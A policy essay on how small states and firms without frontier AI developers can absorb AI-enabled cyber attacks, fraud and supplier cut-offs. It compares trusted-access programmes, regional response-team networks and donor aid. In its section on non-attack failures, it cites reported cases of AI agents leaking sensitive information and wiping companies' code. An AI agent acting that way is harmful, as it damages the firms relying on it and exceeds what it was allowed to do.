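# How small states and firms can absorb risks from frontier AI they do not build

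## What reaches countries and firms that do not build frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these models, but people almost everywhere use them to write software, answer customers and screen payments, and also to break into computers and commit fraud. Countries and firms that do not build these models have little influence over what the next one will be able to do or who will get it, but more over how well they absorb any harm that results. Absorbing a harm means avoiding lasting damage by learning of it early, limiting it, recovering from it and having the means to pay for it.

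Anton Leicht, in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, counts 193 countries that have no frontier developer of their own to tax and regulate. He argues that they may take on the risks and miss the benefits, since criminals can use a model against people in any country, while the gains go first to the customers that developers and the US government choose to serve. Few of the 193 will avoid this by building their own model. Leicht told the interviewer Tom Reed in June 2026 that a competitive one would cost a group of rich allies something like $500 billion over four years, and that probably no treasury would happily pay its share. The World Bank is more hopeful about the benefits. Its *World Development Report 2026* argues that developing countries can gain from AI without giant models of their own, provided they adapt what they import to local languages and institutions. Refusing to import AI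 would not keep the risks out, because a country's criminals or rivals could still use a model to do damage there.

An imaginary island state has 10,000 people, about as many as Tuvalu, and one local bank with forty employees. The government keeps its tax records and email on an American company's servers. The bank rents its account-keeping software from a vendor in another country, sends card payments through a processor somewhere else, and has a customer chatbot that runs on a foreign AI model. Nobody on the island wrote any of this software or could repair it, and residents have no other local bank to use if this one goes down.

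### How the harm arrives

The bank's software, like all software, has flaws. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, such as a login page that lets in anyone who types a certain string of characters. An exploit is a working method of using the flaw, here the string and whatever code delivers it. A patch is a software update that removes the flaw. A flaw the maker does not yet know about has no patch and is called a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to work on it. The bank cannot write patches for software it rents, so it can do little more than install the maker's patches promptly and limit how far an intruder gets.

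In *When machines attack*, a paper for the Bank for International Settlements (an international institution owned by central banks), Yong (2026) describes frontier models that find critical vulnerabilities, develop exploits and carry out multi-step attacks without human direction. Attackers therefore need less skill, time and money. Yong adds that the same abilities help defenders find flaws and spot intruders. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, a note from the International Monetary Fund, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) also expect AI to make the discovery of flaws faster, more frequent and broader.

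The change may matter more for small targets than for big ones. Skilled attackers used to be scarce, and an island bank with little to steal was seldom worth a week of their time. If a model can do that work cheaply, obscurity protects the bank much less. This is inferred, not measured, but small countries do not seem to assume they will be overlooked. In New Zealand, which has about five million people, the central bank made frontier AI the main topic in the cyber section of its November 2026 stability report and warned that banks now have less time to fix flaws, according to News Wire's *Reserve Bank warns AI is speeding up cyber-attacks on NZ banks* (2026). Governments should expect attacks too, since cyber incidents in emerging markets affect public administration far more than any other sector, according to the World Bank's *Beyond just IT*.

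Fraud and impersonation don't require breaking into a computer system, so software patches don't prevent them. A caller with a cloned voice can ask a clerk to release a payment, or a customer can get a convincing message that seems to come from their bank. *The Rise of Cyber Events and Digital Fraud in the Financial Sector* (2026) reports that cyber-enabled fraud has nearly tripled and that under-reporting hides part of it, though it is unclear how much of the growth comes from AI. It also cites industry studies that put scam losses at a higher share of national income in developing economies, even though individual victims in rich countries lose more. In the World Bank's *Major trends shaping finance in emerging markets today*, 85 percent of the regulators covered name digital scams as a top risk to consumers. The same piece puts exposure at 71 percent in Tanzania and 65 percent in Mozambique.

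Biological misuse would reach the island differently. Someone in another country could use a model to help make or modify a pathogen, and infected travellers could then bring it in by plane and start an outbreak. This could happen even if nobody on the island used AI. The health ministry would have to respond with hospital beds, border checks and vaccines that it also buys from abroad.

A bought AI system can also fail without an attack. For example, the bank's imported fraud filter might start blocking ordinary transfers on the day the government pays salaries. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), an essay for the research organisation RAND, collects real failures of this general kind, in which AI agents leaked sensitive information, wiped companies' code or disrupted commercial platforms. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of the "normal accident".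 In a system with many interacting parts and little slack between them, small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, so some accidents will happen however careful the operator is. Jackson also cites a survey by the consulting firm Deloitte in which only one in five companies already using AI had mature rules for running autonomous agents.

The service may also stop. According to Leicht, the US government used its export-control powers in a dispute with the American developer Anthropic in the first half of 2026, which effectively cut off worldwide access to the company's Claude Fable 5 model. An outage at a large supplier has much the same effect, and it hits many customers at once. The OECD, the rich countries' economic research body, warns that reliance on a few cloud and software vendors can turn one firm's breakdown into a shock for many institutions. The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier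 AI poses 'most immediate concern'* reported that Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, an international watchdog, has urged financial firms and technology providers to prepare for simultaneous disruption of "multiple firms or shared technology dependencies".

Jackson also lists mass job losses and AI systems that deliberately cause harm. These dangers are real, but they mostly call for different institutions from those that handle sudden shocks.

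### Four jobs and who does them

Absorbing a shock takes four kinds of work: knowing, reducing, responding, and recovering and paying.

Knowing means finding out what a new model makes possible before facing it in an attack. In a few countries, part of this is done by an AI security institute (some call it an AI safety institute), a public body that tests advanced models and advises the government. Most governments have no such institute and depend on published results or on what friendly governments tell them. Warnings about particular flaws and attacks come through a computer emergency response team (CERT, or CSIRT in many countries), which issues alerts and handles cyber incidents for a country or a sector.

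Reducing a risk means making an attack less likely to work and less damaging when it does. A regulator usually sets the rules, such as requiring banks to install patches within a set number of days and keep offline copies of their records, and the firms carry them out. When an attack succeeds, the CERT leads the response. The World Bank (2025) compares these teams to firefighters, which is partly fair, but a CERT mostly advises the people who deal with the attack themselves.

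A firm pays for recovery from its own reserves or insurance, and the treasury pays as a last resort. Firms in poorer countries often lack insurance. Developing economies hold only 13.2 percent of the world's insurance assets, and over the past decade insurance has on average left 58 percent of natural disaster losses uncovered, according to the World Bank's *Harnessing technology to finance small firms and create jobs*. Losses from cyber attacks are unlikely to be better covered. Besides repair costs, banks could also face a loss of confidence. The IMF warned in May 2026 that extreme losses from a cyber incident could strain a lender's funding and cast doubt on its solvency, as Dawn's *IMF warns of 'inevitable' AI cyber threats* reported.

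Real events do not fit this division of labour very well. Ghana has more than thirty million people, far more than the island, but it builds no frontier AI either. *Cyber attacks paralyze digital services at several Ghanaian banks* (2026), from the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman (not the British magazine), reports that on Friday 27 November 2026 customers of four banks (Access, Fidelity, First Atlantic and GCB) had trouble with their banking apps and with the short dial codes for banking on a basic phone. The next day the central bank's governor, Johnson Asiama, spoke of "agent swarm" attacks, in which many AI agents work in parallel. The central bank had not confirmed that the attackers used AI, so the case is weaker evidence about AI than the headlines suggest.

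The Ghana case is very useful evidence about who does what. The central bank led the response, working with the national Cyber Security Authority, the banks and the company that runs payments between them, according to allAfrica's *Ghana* (2026). Its bluntest measure was a cap on daily withdrawals from bank accounts and mobile money wallets, which no CERT can impose. By 6 December it reported that the attacks were largely contained and deposits were safe. Elhanan Owureku Asare, a central bank official, said the institutions must bear the operational losses, according to The New Statesman's *Bank of Ghana prioritizes containing AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). Traders who could not take mobile payments for a weekend presumably had to absorb their own losses.

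Ghana's losses had been growing well before that weekend. The Cyber Security Authority recorded 4,938 incidents from January to September 2026, about 7 percent more than the 4,604 in all of 2025. Incident counts alone would have made the year look fairly normal, but losses rose more than ninefold, from 22.5 million cedis to 209.7 million, according to The New Statesman's *Cyberattacks disrupt mobile banking and money services in Ghana* (2026).

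### Why size matters

If the island runs its own CERT around the clock, each desk needs 24 × 7 = 168 hours of work a week. At 35 hours per person, that takes 168 ÷ 35 = 4.8, or about five people. Allowing for eight weeks a year of holidays, illness and training brings it closer to six. One person on a night shift can notice an alarm but cannot call the bank and examine the infected machine at the same time, so a serious team needs two desks, or ten people even before allowing for absences.

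A team of ten is one person for every 1,000 inhabitants of the island, but one for every 500,000 in a state of five million, the size of New Zealand. If each post costs about as much as average income per head, the island spends 0.1 percent of its national income on the team and the larger state 0.0002 percent. Specialists cost a good deal more than that, and the island would probably have to recruit them from abroad.

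The comparison slightly understates the larger state's needs, since it has more computers and more incidents and in practice would want more than two desks. But the first ten people are a fixed cost, because night cover takes as many shifts for 10,000 people as for five million. The island could settle for two officers and a phone that somebody answers at weekends. Plenty of organisations do something like this, but the Ghanaian attacks, which ran from a Friday through a Sunday, show the risk of such thin weekend cover.

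The same arithmetic applies to the bank. Five people to watch one screen would be an eighth of its forty staff, while a bank with 4,000 employees would hardly notice them. Managed security providers exist for this reason. They monitor and defend many customers' systems for a fee, which spreads the cost of one night shift across all of them. Testing a frontier model also has a fixed cost, since the work is the same whoever wants the results. Losses are harder for a small country to pay for, but for a different reason: a large country's bad luck averages out over hundreds of banks, while the island has only one.

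Weak cyber defences and fragile financial systems often go together. The World Bank's *Finance and Prosperity 2026* (2026), a study of financial sectors in low- and middle-income countries, found that 77 percent of the emerging and developing economies with the highest financial-sector risk also have weak cyber capacity. Bank staff reported the figure in a blog post on 17 November 2026, when the study came out. It covers only that high-risk group, not all developing countries, and does not measure attacks or losses. The New Statesman's *World Bank reports high cyber risks in emerging economies* (2026) compares it with 12 percent for high-income countries, but the second figure covers rich countries in general, not just those with high financial-sector risk. A country in the 77 percent has both a good chance of a successful attack and a banking system poorly placed to absorb one.

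### Four answers

People propose four ways for small states and firms to deal with these risks. The first is to get access to the strongest models, so that defenders can use them at least as early as attackers do. Non-American organisations had to wait when Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to a short list of users in April 2026. The second is to pool with other countries through a regional CERT network, a standing arrangement for sharing warnings and help, and to use donors' money for capacity building, which is outside help meant to leave a country better able to run its own cyber security. The third is to spend the money at home on basic defences such as patching, backups and stronger logins, which supporters think blunt most attacks whether or not AI planned them. The fourth is to get developers and their governments to limit what the models will do and for whom.

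A rich country can do all four. On the island, the official who would negotiate for model access is probably also the one who should check the backups, so the order matters a great deal.

Cyber attack is the best test of the four answers, mainly because it has the longest record. Governments have run CERTs and donors have paid for them for decades. The World Bank alone supported 64 countries between 2014 and 2024, and its *Trust by Design* (2026) lists new national teams in Bhutan, Bangladesh, Sierra Leone and the Kyrgyz Republic. The attacks of 2026 then put some of that work under strain. There is much less evidence on the other harms, and not all the lessons from cyber attack will transfer to them. The staffing arithmetic for a night shift should hold for a disease-surveillance desk as well as for a CERT. Lessons about recovery are less likely to transfer, because a bank can restore its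 accounts from the previous night's backup and a hospital has no equivalent for harmed patients. Two decades of response-team work are least relevant when a supplier's government orders a cut-off, because no CERT can undo it.

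## The case for getting access to the strongest models

One argument for small countries seeking the strongest models is that they need them for defence. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht expects hostile states and criminals to have AI close to the best, since they can steal a model, trick one past its safeguards (a "jailbreak") or download an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can copy and run. A country that defends itself with something weaker starts at a disadvantage. Leicht grants that nobody yet knows whether AI will help attack or defence more, but he says research keeps finding that better models do better at both. He argues that if the two sides are nearly level, a small difference between their models could decide the outcome of many individual attacks.

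How soon attackers will have such tools is partly guesswork. According to *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, most assessments suggest that China either already has models with strong cyber abilities or will have them in slightly less than a year. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic expected many other developers to match its restricted Claude Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, and warned that they could release their models without safeguards against misuse. That range runs from December 2026 to June 2027, so a government that opens negotiations now is already in that period.

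Building a rival model would take far too long. In *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a Tony Blair Institute paper, Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026) estimate that the United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15 percent, and count only 32 countries with data centres built for AI. Leicht adds that even the most ambitious projects elsewhere promise only to match last year's American capacity. He is especially wary of national champions like France's Mistral, because such projects fail slowly. A minister who has put a few hundred million into one keeps hearing that it is going well, and puts off a deal to import AI until the money is gone.

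Tony Blair, the former British prime minister, writes in the institute's foreword that failing to get and use the best systems is "itself one of the greatest threats to sovereignty today". By sovereignty he means having real choices, not owning everything. His argument is somewhat weakened by the fact that a country that buys access depends on foreigners too. Song and colleagues accept this, and want governments to keep some computing capacity at home for health care, core administration and national security in case outside supply fails.

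Defenders may need special access programmes even if criminals work with only near-frontier models. An ordinary public model would presumably be capable enough to match them, but developers train public models to refuse some security requests, because a defender's request for a working exploit to test a flaw looks just like an attacker's. An attacker with a jailbroken model avoids these refusals. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported that OpenAI's restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6 percent on CyberGym, a test of whether an AI agent can reproduce known vulnerabilities, against 81.8 percent for the ordinary GPT-5.5. This small gap suggests that what a model is permitted to do may matter as much as its skill, although one benchmark could miss differences on harder work.

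### How a trusted access programme works

Under a trusted access programme, an AI company gives vetted defenders a model, or a less restricted version of one, that the public cannot use. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI would worry less about what its models can do and more about who is using them. Its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, is the easier one to follow because the company publishes the terms.

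An organisation first fills in a form that identifies it and a contact person, describes its existing relationship with OpenAI and sets out the security work it wants to do. The person who signs must have the authority to do so, and then goes through an identity check that requires a government-issued document and basic facts about the business. OpenAI approves specific accounts and users, and the organisation may give access only to staff who need it.

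Approved users may then use the models to look for flaws, study malware, respond to incidents and test systems they have permission to test. They may not break into anything without permission, steal passwords, build destructive tools or help an organisation under sanctions. Since August, OpenAI has offered this access in two tiers under Daybreak, its wider programme for defenders. Daybreak Blue provides mainline models for common defensive work, and Daybreak Red provides specialised cyber models for more sensitive tasks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders' Hands* says that OpenAI provides Red to enterprises as a managed service because of the risk of misuse.

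Governments have a narrower version, Government Trusted Access for Cyber. It covers defensive work for an approved government mission, on government systems or on infrastructure that a government has validated as protected. It does not cover ordinary corporate security or resale. The imaginary island's CERT could use it to defend the tax records, and probably the bank too if the government formally listed the bank as protected infrastructure. Otherwise the bank would have to submit its own application.

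The bank might be disappointed with the access it got. It rents its account-keeping software and presumably has no copy of the code, so it cannot ask a model to read through it. It also may not test the vendor's live system by attacking it, since OpenAI's terms forbid that without the vendor's permission. Using the model to go through its own logs and check its own settings would be useful, but the vendor needs the access most.

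Money may be less of an obstacle than it sounds. Developers usually charge by the token, a piece of text slightly shorter than the average word. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month, according to *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (Zorz, 2026). At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, that would cost $300,000 a month, and an island that used a thousandth as much would pay $300. The strongest models probably cost several times more, and Anthropic did not state a price in its June announcement. But the bill grows with use, whereas the island must pay for a full night shift however few attacks come.

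Supporters' best argument for giving very small countries access is that strong models can make up for a shortage of experts, but this is only partly true because people still have to judge what the models find. When Poland's response team, CERT Polska, used OpenAI's models to help find six vulnerabilities in the software on MikroTik's network equipment, its researchers directed the work and checked the findings on real systems. Vetting also takes staff time. OpenAI offers training along with the tools, but the pilot it announced in September is for American state, local, tribal and territorial bodies, and runs through MS-ISAC, an organisation that shares threat warnings among them.

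Once admitted, a customer must report any suspected misuse immediately and keep the information on its form up to date. OpenAI lists "preserving visibility and control in deployment" among the five aims of its cyber action plan, and the terms let it ask for more documents, add conditions, or suspend or end access at its sole discretion without a refund. A response team could therefore lose access in the middle of an attack. If a customer breaks the rules and a third party sues, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, with no cap on liability, unless it is a government whose law forbids such a promise.

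### Who has got in

Anthropic chose its users more narrowly. In early April 2026, its Project Glasswing gave roughly 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own code. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, health care, communications and hardware. Each has to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it gets access.

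For small states, the selection rule matters more than the number of countries. Anthropic picked organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if attacked, and estimates that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. No company that serves only Iceland, New Zealand or the island could come near that figure. But the rule favours software vendors, and many of the new partners are vendors whose products other organisations and governments rely on. The island might therefore benefit without being a partner, if its bank's software supplier is one.

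Software that only a few small countries use may have nobody with access to the strongest models to check it, which is a good reason for those countries to want access themselves. Anthropic agrees that 200 partners are too few. It says hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but in June it did not think its safeguards were strong enough for a general release. Meanwhile, it offered Claude Security, a scanning product built on its public models.

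OpenAI approached a wider group of governments. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reported that in April it briefed US federal agencies, state governments and the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing group of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), from 8 July, names Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, France, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands and EU institutions such as the cyber agency ENISA as partners in Trusted Access for Cyber, and mentions a separate arrangement with Britain. All of these countries are rich, and nearly all are US treaty allies. The July list does not include New Zealand or any government in Africa, Latin America or South Asia.

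Ukraine came next, on 23 September. Its Ministry of Digital Transformation will use Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure such as hospitals and the power grid. Ukraine's response team handled nearly 6,000 incidents in 2025, about 16 a day. Dmytro Kushneruk, the country's consul general in San Francisco, said people read through thousands of log entries to find the few that matter, and that the aim was to make defenders faster, not to replace them. InternetUA's *OpenAI надасть Україні систему Daybreak* (2026), which relays a BBC report, says Ukraine gets the system free.

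Reports disagree about how much money came with the Ukrainian agreement. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Ukraine partner on 'Daybreak' program to protect power grids*, wrote that OpenAI was pledging over $1 billion in subsidised tokens to support it. But OpenAI had announced $1 billion three weeks earlier, on 3 September, and its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) calls that money a "global commitment" to subsidised access, training and support. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) also described it as money for essential services around the world. Both figures almost certainly refer to the same $1 billion, and Ukraine gets a share of it.

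The word "global" also needs some qualification. OpenAI put American water systems, electricity operators, local governments and community banks first, with partner countries to follow within weeks. It wants the credit used within six months, by early March 2027. It did not set aside an amount for partner countries, so how much is left for them depends on how quickly American utilities spend it.

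Iceland is the most useful example for other small states, since it has only about 400,000 people. *Iceland Brings AI Into Cyber Defense* (Teige, 2026) reports that on 4 November its government announced access through the government programme for CERT-IS, the national response team, and Umbra, the government's information technology service centre. OpenAI's terms would have required an applicant with authority to sign, staff who could pass the identity check and an approved defensive purpose. These demands are modest on paper, but Iceland also already had a team that handles intrusions and an office that runs government computers, so it had people to use the model and systems to examine with it. The imaginary island keeps its records on an American company's servers and has perhaps two people for all of this work. It is too early to know whether Iceland's agencies are any safer.

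NATO, of which Iceland is a member, has gone furthest. Its Communications and Information Agency gives the alliance's core institutions access to OpenAI's cyber models. According to Zorz, teams at the alliance's 2026 Crossed Swords exercise also used Daybreak to develop and test AI agents for cyber operations, with the aim of keeping people in control. The results in Europe so far look real. ENISA and the EU's own response team reviewed 27 software projects using models from several companies, and the software's maintainers confirmed 95 percent of the 88 possible flaws they assessed. Those organisations are well staffed, though, and a two-person office might not do as well.

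### What a country gives in return

Countries offer different things in return for access, and money is often the smaller part. Song and colleagues advise governments to add up demand across their whole economy, because suppliers favour countries that will clearly buy a lot. They also suggest that countries with cheap electricity use it to attract data centres. Ukraine can offer data and intelligence, which are rarer. Jamie MacColl of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, told the BBC that technology companies have long helped Ukraine partly out of altruism and partly because this information is valuable to them.

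Access can also depend on political alignment. According to Song and colleagues, the United Arab Emirates got secure access to American computing power by accepting export controls and limits on its collaboration with China, while Singapore has kept working with both countries. Leicht thinks most countries should choose America as their supplier, but notes that the US government has become more interested in using technology deals to win other foreign policy concessions. He is not a neutral observer, since he co-wrote a report on how the United States could promote AI exports to its allies.

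OpenAI writes in its July statement about helping "democratic societies" and works with allied governments, so undemocratic or non-aligned governments must guess where they stand. Organisations under sanctions are excluded. The island is likely to be eligible, but it has no spare electricity, hardly any demand and little data that anyone wants. It has a vote at the United Nations, but a small state may reasonably dislike being asked to trade that for access.

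### What the companies gain

The obvious objection is that OpenAI's $1 billion commitment to Daybreak is a sales campaign. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* points out that the money is credit against OpenAI's own products. The credit presumably costs OpenAI less than its face value, and a six-month subsidy looks a lot like a free trial. OpenAI also sells the kind of technology that makes the attacks cheaper.

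OpenAI replies mainly that time is short. Sasha Baker, its head of national security policy, told an audience in New York that the company is rushing to reach governments and infrastructure operators because bad actors will use these tools as they spread, leaving only a "window of time" to patch first. OpenAI also says that no single company can secure the systems everyone depends on, and it has published the design of its own system for finding and fixing flaws so that others can copy it. Anthropic similarly argues that other developers will soon have equally capable models whatever it does.

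When a Polish researcher finds a flaw and MikroTik fixes it, the flaw is gone for every owner of that equipment who installs the update, whatever OpenAI's reasons for offering the model. That is a decent answer to the charge of bad motives, but a poor answer to what happens in the seventh month, when the credit runs out and a water utility has already rebuilt its routine around the product. Dylan Browne, who runs NATO's agency, seems to have thought about this, since he wants to use what the agency learns about costs to compare rival suppliers before buying.

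Leicht advises countries to plan for three problems with suppliers. The first is rising prices, and he suggests that countries own the software around the model so that they can switch to another company's model. Ukraine already had tools from Google when OpenAI arrived, and the EU reviewers were using several companies' models. Suppliers might also ration access when computing power runs short. Nobody can stockpile AI, so he recommends buying from providers in several places. The worst case is a complete cut-off, as in the American export dispute earlier in 2026. He proposes preparing for this with secure domestic servers for national security work and a weaker model from a close ally as a fallback.

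Leicht also wants governments to sign framework agreements with the big developers that cover private firms as well as ministries, because terms that a company can change at will are a weak basis for something a country depends on. But he is writing for middle powers, and an island of 10,000 people could not do most of this. It could keep its software flexible and perhaps sign with two suppliers, but it would have little power to negotiate terms alone. Leicht advises middle powers to negotiate jointly, and the island has even more need to do so.

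## The case for pooling with other countries and using donor help

A small state that has little to offer an AI company can try approaching it together with others. A 2026 comment from the London think tank Chatham House, *In the face of growing AI cyber threats*, describes two options for middle powers. Under alignment, a country trades data, energy or favourable treatment for access to an American or Chinese company's models. Under coordination, countries work with each other first and deal with the companies as a group. Chatham House accepts that alignment suits some countries, since the next big jump in cyber capability will probably come from the United States or China. But an aligned country has no guarantee of getting the best models in a crisis, when it needs them most.

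Chatham House proposes building on a loose network in which the EU, Britain, Kenya, Japan and others already share information about AI risks, and extending it to threat warnings and response teams that can cross borders. It also points to interests that a bloc shares with the AI companies, which want customers to trust them and don't want a breakdown that spreads through whole systems. Finally, it suggests that countries like Switzerland, Singapore and Britain could host discreet diplomatic channels for use in an AI cyber crisis. These would matter more if talks between Washington and Beijing stalled.

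### What a bloc can bargain with

The EU is the best evidence that AI companies listen to blocs. It said in the spring that Anthropic had offered it access to Mythos after talks, and OpenAI decided to let the European Commission use its restricted cyber model. But the EU has about 450 million fairly rich people and writes rules that the companies have to follow. Fifteen islands like the imaginary one would have 150,000 people between them, fewer than half as many as Iceland. OpenAI would earn almost nothing from them, and their banks could fail without threatening any other country's financial system. They might embarrass a company that had promised to help defenders worldwide and then turned them all down, which is weak leverage but more than one island has alone.

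A bloc also has to stay together. A longer Chatham House paper on national AI strategies argues that sharing works best when states face a common threat, trust each other and can enforce collective discipline. It recommends common procurement standards so that suppliers deal with one large customer. It says small groups would probably manage this more easily than large, varied ones.

It is hard to keep small states bargaining as a bloc because some do well on their own. RSIS's *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025), a commentary from a Singapore research school, describes how Singapore, Ireland and Switzerland have made themselves hard to do without by hosting data centres, corporate research and talent. Google alone has committed more than $850 million to Singapore. The states a bloc would most want as members therefore have the least need to join. The bargaining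 argument holds only if they turn down better private deals or gain something else from the group, such as safer neighbours.

*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a proposal on the OECD's AI policy site, goes further, suggesting that countries outside the United States and China build a model jointly. It compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. Training costs the same however many countries use the model, so the members could split that cost and each run the model on its own computers. Sensitive data could stay at home, because each country's computing centre can train on its own data and send out only the resulting changes to the model (federated learning). The proposal's precedents are CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and the aircraft maker Airbus.

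According to the proposal, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the two leaders. That count includes people who grew up in India or Canada and now work in California, and a consortium would have to tempt them away. The proposal puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, rising to several billion within a few years. Leicht's figure of $500 billion is much higher, probably because a developer has to keep building data centres and new models to stay competitive. The island doesn't need to settle the cost, because even a joint model would almost certainly come too late to help with the attacks expected by mid-2027. The island would also still be a customer, though perhaps of a supplier it trusted more.

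### Sharing a response team

The fixed-cost argument for pooling is stronger for cheaper services, such as a night shift. If fifteen islands share the team of ten, each pays about 0.007 percent of its national income instead of 0.1 percent. Each still needs perhaps two of its own officers to deal with local banks and ministries, which adds 0.02 percent. The total is a little over a quarter of the cost of going alone, and it includes cover at night and on weekends.

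The eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) pool some of their cybersecurity work. *Singapore and ASEAN Member States Deepen Commitment to Enhance Collective Cybersecurity* (Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, 2024) announced the opening of a regional computer emergency response team (CERT) in Singapore in October 2024. The CERT coordinates information between national teams, keeps a list of expert contacts, and hosts training and exercises. Members take turns leading the task force that guides it. Running it costs $10.1 million over ten years, or about $92,000 a year for each member if they split it equally.

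ASEAN's members share a centre, but Singapore pays for all of it. The case shows that a shared centre is cheap, but it is much weaker evidence on whether a group of poor countries would fund one together. The centre also doesn't replace national teams. ASEAN's draft strategy for 2021 to 2025 specified that the regional body must not take over the operational role of any member's own computer emergency response team (CERT).

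### How a warning should travel

Suppose the island belongs to a regional network, and the vendor of its bank's software also serves banks in four neighbouring countries. An intruder starts copying customer files at one of those banks. The company that monitors the bank's systems notices, and the bank calls its national CERT. The process can fail at this first step, because a bank that fears for its reputation may not report the intrusion.

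The CERT's analysts work out that the intruder got in through a flaw in the vendor's login page. They note traces other teams could look for, such as the attacker's internet address and a digital fingerprint of the file left behind. They leave out the bank's name, mark who may see the information and post it on a sharing platform such as MISP, which is free.

On the island, the duty officer gets the alert and asks the bank to search its logs for the same address. If the address appears, the island has an intruder too and can ask the network for help. If it doesn't, the bank blocks the address and temporarily shuts off outside logins. Meanwhile, the network's secretariat compares reports. Three break-ins in one night suggest a problem with the vendor rather than one careless bank. A single CERT then contacts the vendor for everyone, and the teams keep the flaw secret until a patch is ready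 so that they don't help other attackers. Each national CERT then tells its own banks to install the patch and checks that they have.

ENISA provides the secretariat for the EU's network of national response teams and helps with the disclosure of flaws that could seriously affect more than one country. *The EU CSIRTs Network*, a description by France's national team, CERT-FR, mentions several ways members cooperate to get a clear picture of a flaw or an incident. The full network also meets three times a year, which probably matters because people share embarrassing information more readily with someone they have met. The exchange is voluntary, though. Under the text in the Official Journal of the European Union (2017), the teams may look for a coordinated response to an incident inside one country if that country's team asks, and they identify one "where possible".

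Southeast Asia is at an earlier stage. The OECD reports that ASEAN's response teams held their first in-person drill in October 2025 and used it to test a regional system for exchanging threat information. In its strategy for 2026 to 2030, ASEAN (2026) acknowledges that it still has to strengthen real-time sharing in a crisis, and that differences in definitions and procedures can slow members down. It plans a feasibility study on regional crisis response.

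Small countries should gain most from a warning network. The network does nothing for the first victim, but small countries have few banks, so the first victim will usually be somewhere else. This advantage depends on attackers moving between targets slowly enough for the warning to arrive first. If many AI agents attack banks in five countries within the same hour, the network can help the countries understand what happened and find the fix, but the alert comes too late to prevent the break-ins.

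### The playbook small states wrote for themselves

Sharing advice is the cheapest way for small states to pool resources. The Forum of Small States, which Singapore helped set up in 1992, now has 108 members, more than half of the UN's members. The *AI Playbook for Small States* (2024), compiled by Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, with Rwanda's technology ministry, collects what Forum members have tried. Twenty-four countries contributed or commented, including Denmark, Switzerland, Lesotho, Fiji and Timor-Leste.

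The members listed similar problems: little money, small markets, scarce data and too few experts. The playbook advises them to train specialists and the general workforce, rent cloud computing for work that is not sensitive, and concentrate on a few industries. Mauritius, for example, uses drones and AI to manage its cane fields. In Rwanda, which has roughly one doctor per 10,000 patients, AI chatbots help call-centre nurses decide who needs urgent care. The playbook also advises governments to try out AI in their own services first, use existing privacy and misinformation laws before writing new ones, and use free testing tools. The final chapter encourages small states to share resources and speak together in international talks.

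The advice on adopting AI is sensible, but it gives an official very little help with absorbing an attack. It mentions cyber attacks in a parenthesis, in a list of risks from using AI systems. It gives no guidance on setting up a response team, keeping backups, paying for losses or coping when a foreign supplier cuts off a model. It encourages members to raise their collective voice on rules but not to buy AI jointly, though a group this size might have some commercial weight as a buyer. This is partly because IMDA published it in September 2024, well before Mythos. IMDA also calls it a living document, so the forum could add a chapter on attacks without setting up anything new.

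### Why richer countries should pay

The argument for donor help starts with the harm that weak security in one country can cause in others. In 2017 a worm, a malicious program that spreads by itself, disrupted hospitals across England and hit more than 200,000 computer systems worldwide, according to Chatham House. Any unprotected machine that a worm reaches can pass it on, so a rich country has a selfish reason to care about patching in poor ones. But England is rich and its hospitals had unpatched machines too, so the argument supports paying for security wherever it is weakest, which is not always abroad.

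The other reason is that poor countries cannot afford it alone. Barmpaliou and Pawlak (2025) argue in *Between Ambition and Pragmatism*, a report for the EU's security research institute, that the cost of cyber expertise falls disproportionately on low- and middle-income countries and that the gap in capability is widening. A UN expert group also acknowledged in 2015 that developing countries might be unable to follow the agreed rules of good behaviour in cyberspace until they had the capacity to do so.

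Donors have their own reasons for helping, and Barmpaliou and Pawlak advise recipients to find out which part of a donor government is paying. The US State Department's cybercrime programme, for instance, dates from 2004 and belongs to its law enforcement bureau, so a country that applies there is likely to get help with investigations and prosecutions. Australia concentrates on the Indo-Pacific. It worked with Pacific governments to set up a centre in Vanuatu that analyses security threats, and in 2023 it announced teams that fly in after a cyber attack if a government asks. This help is generous, and it also gives Australia influence and information in a region it cares about. A recipient can accept mixed motives as long as the help matches what it needs.

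In 2021, UN member states agreed ten principles for cyber capacity building. Under these principles, help should be sustainable, have a clear purpose, and be evidence-based, politically neutral and free of conditions. It should respect the recipient's sovereignty and may include access to technology. It should respond to what the recipient asks for, and the recipient should own the result and share in the design and evaluation. Both sides should protect the recipient's confidential plans and any sensitive information, and respect human rights.

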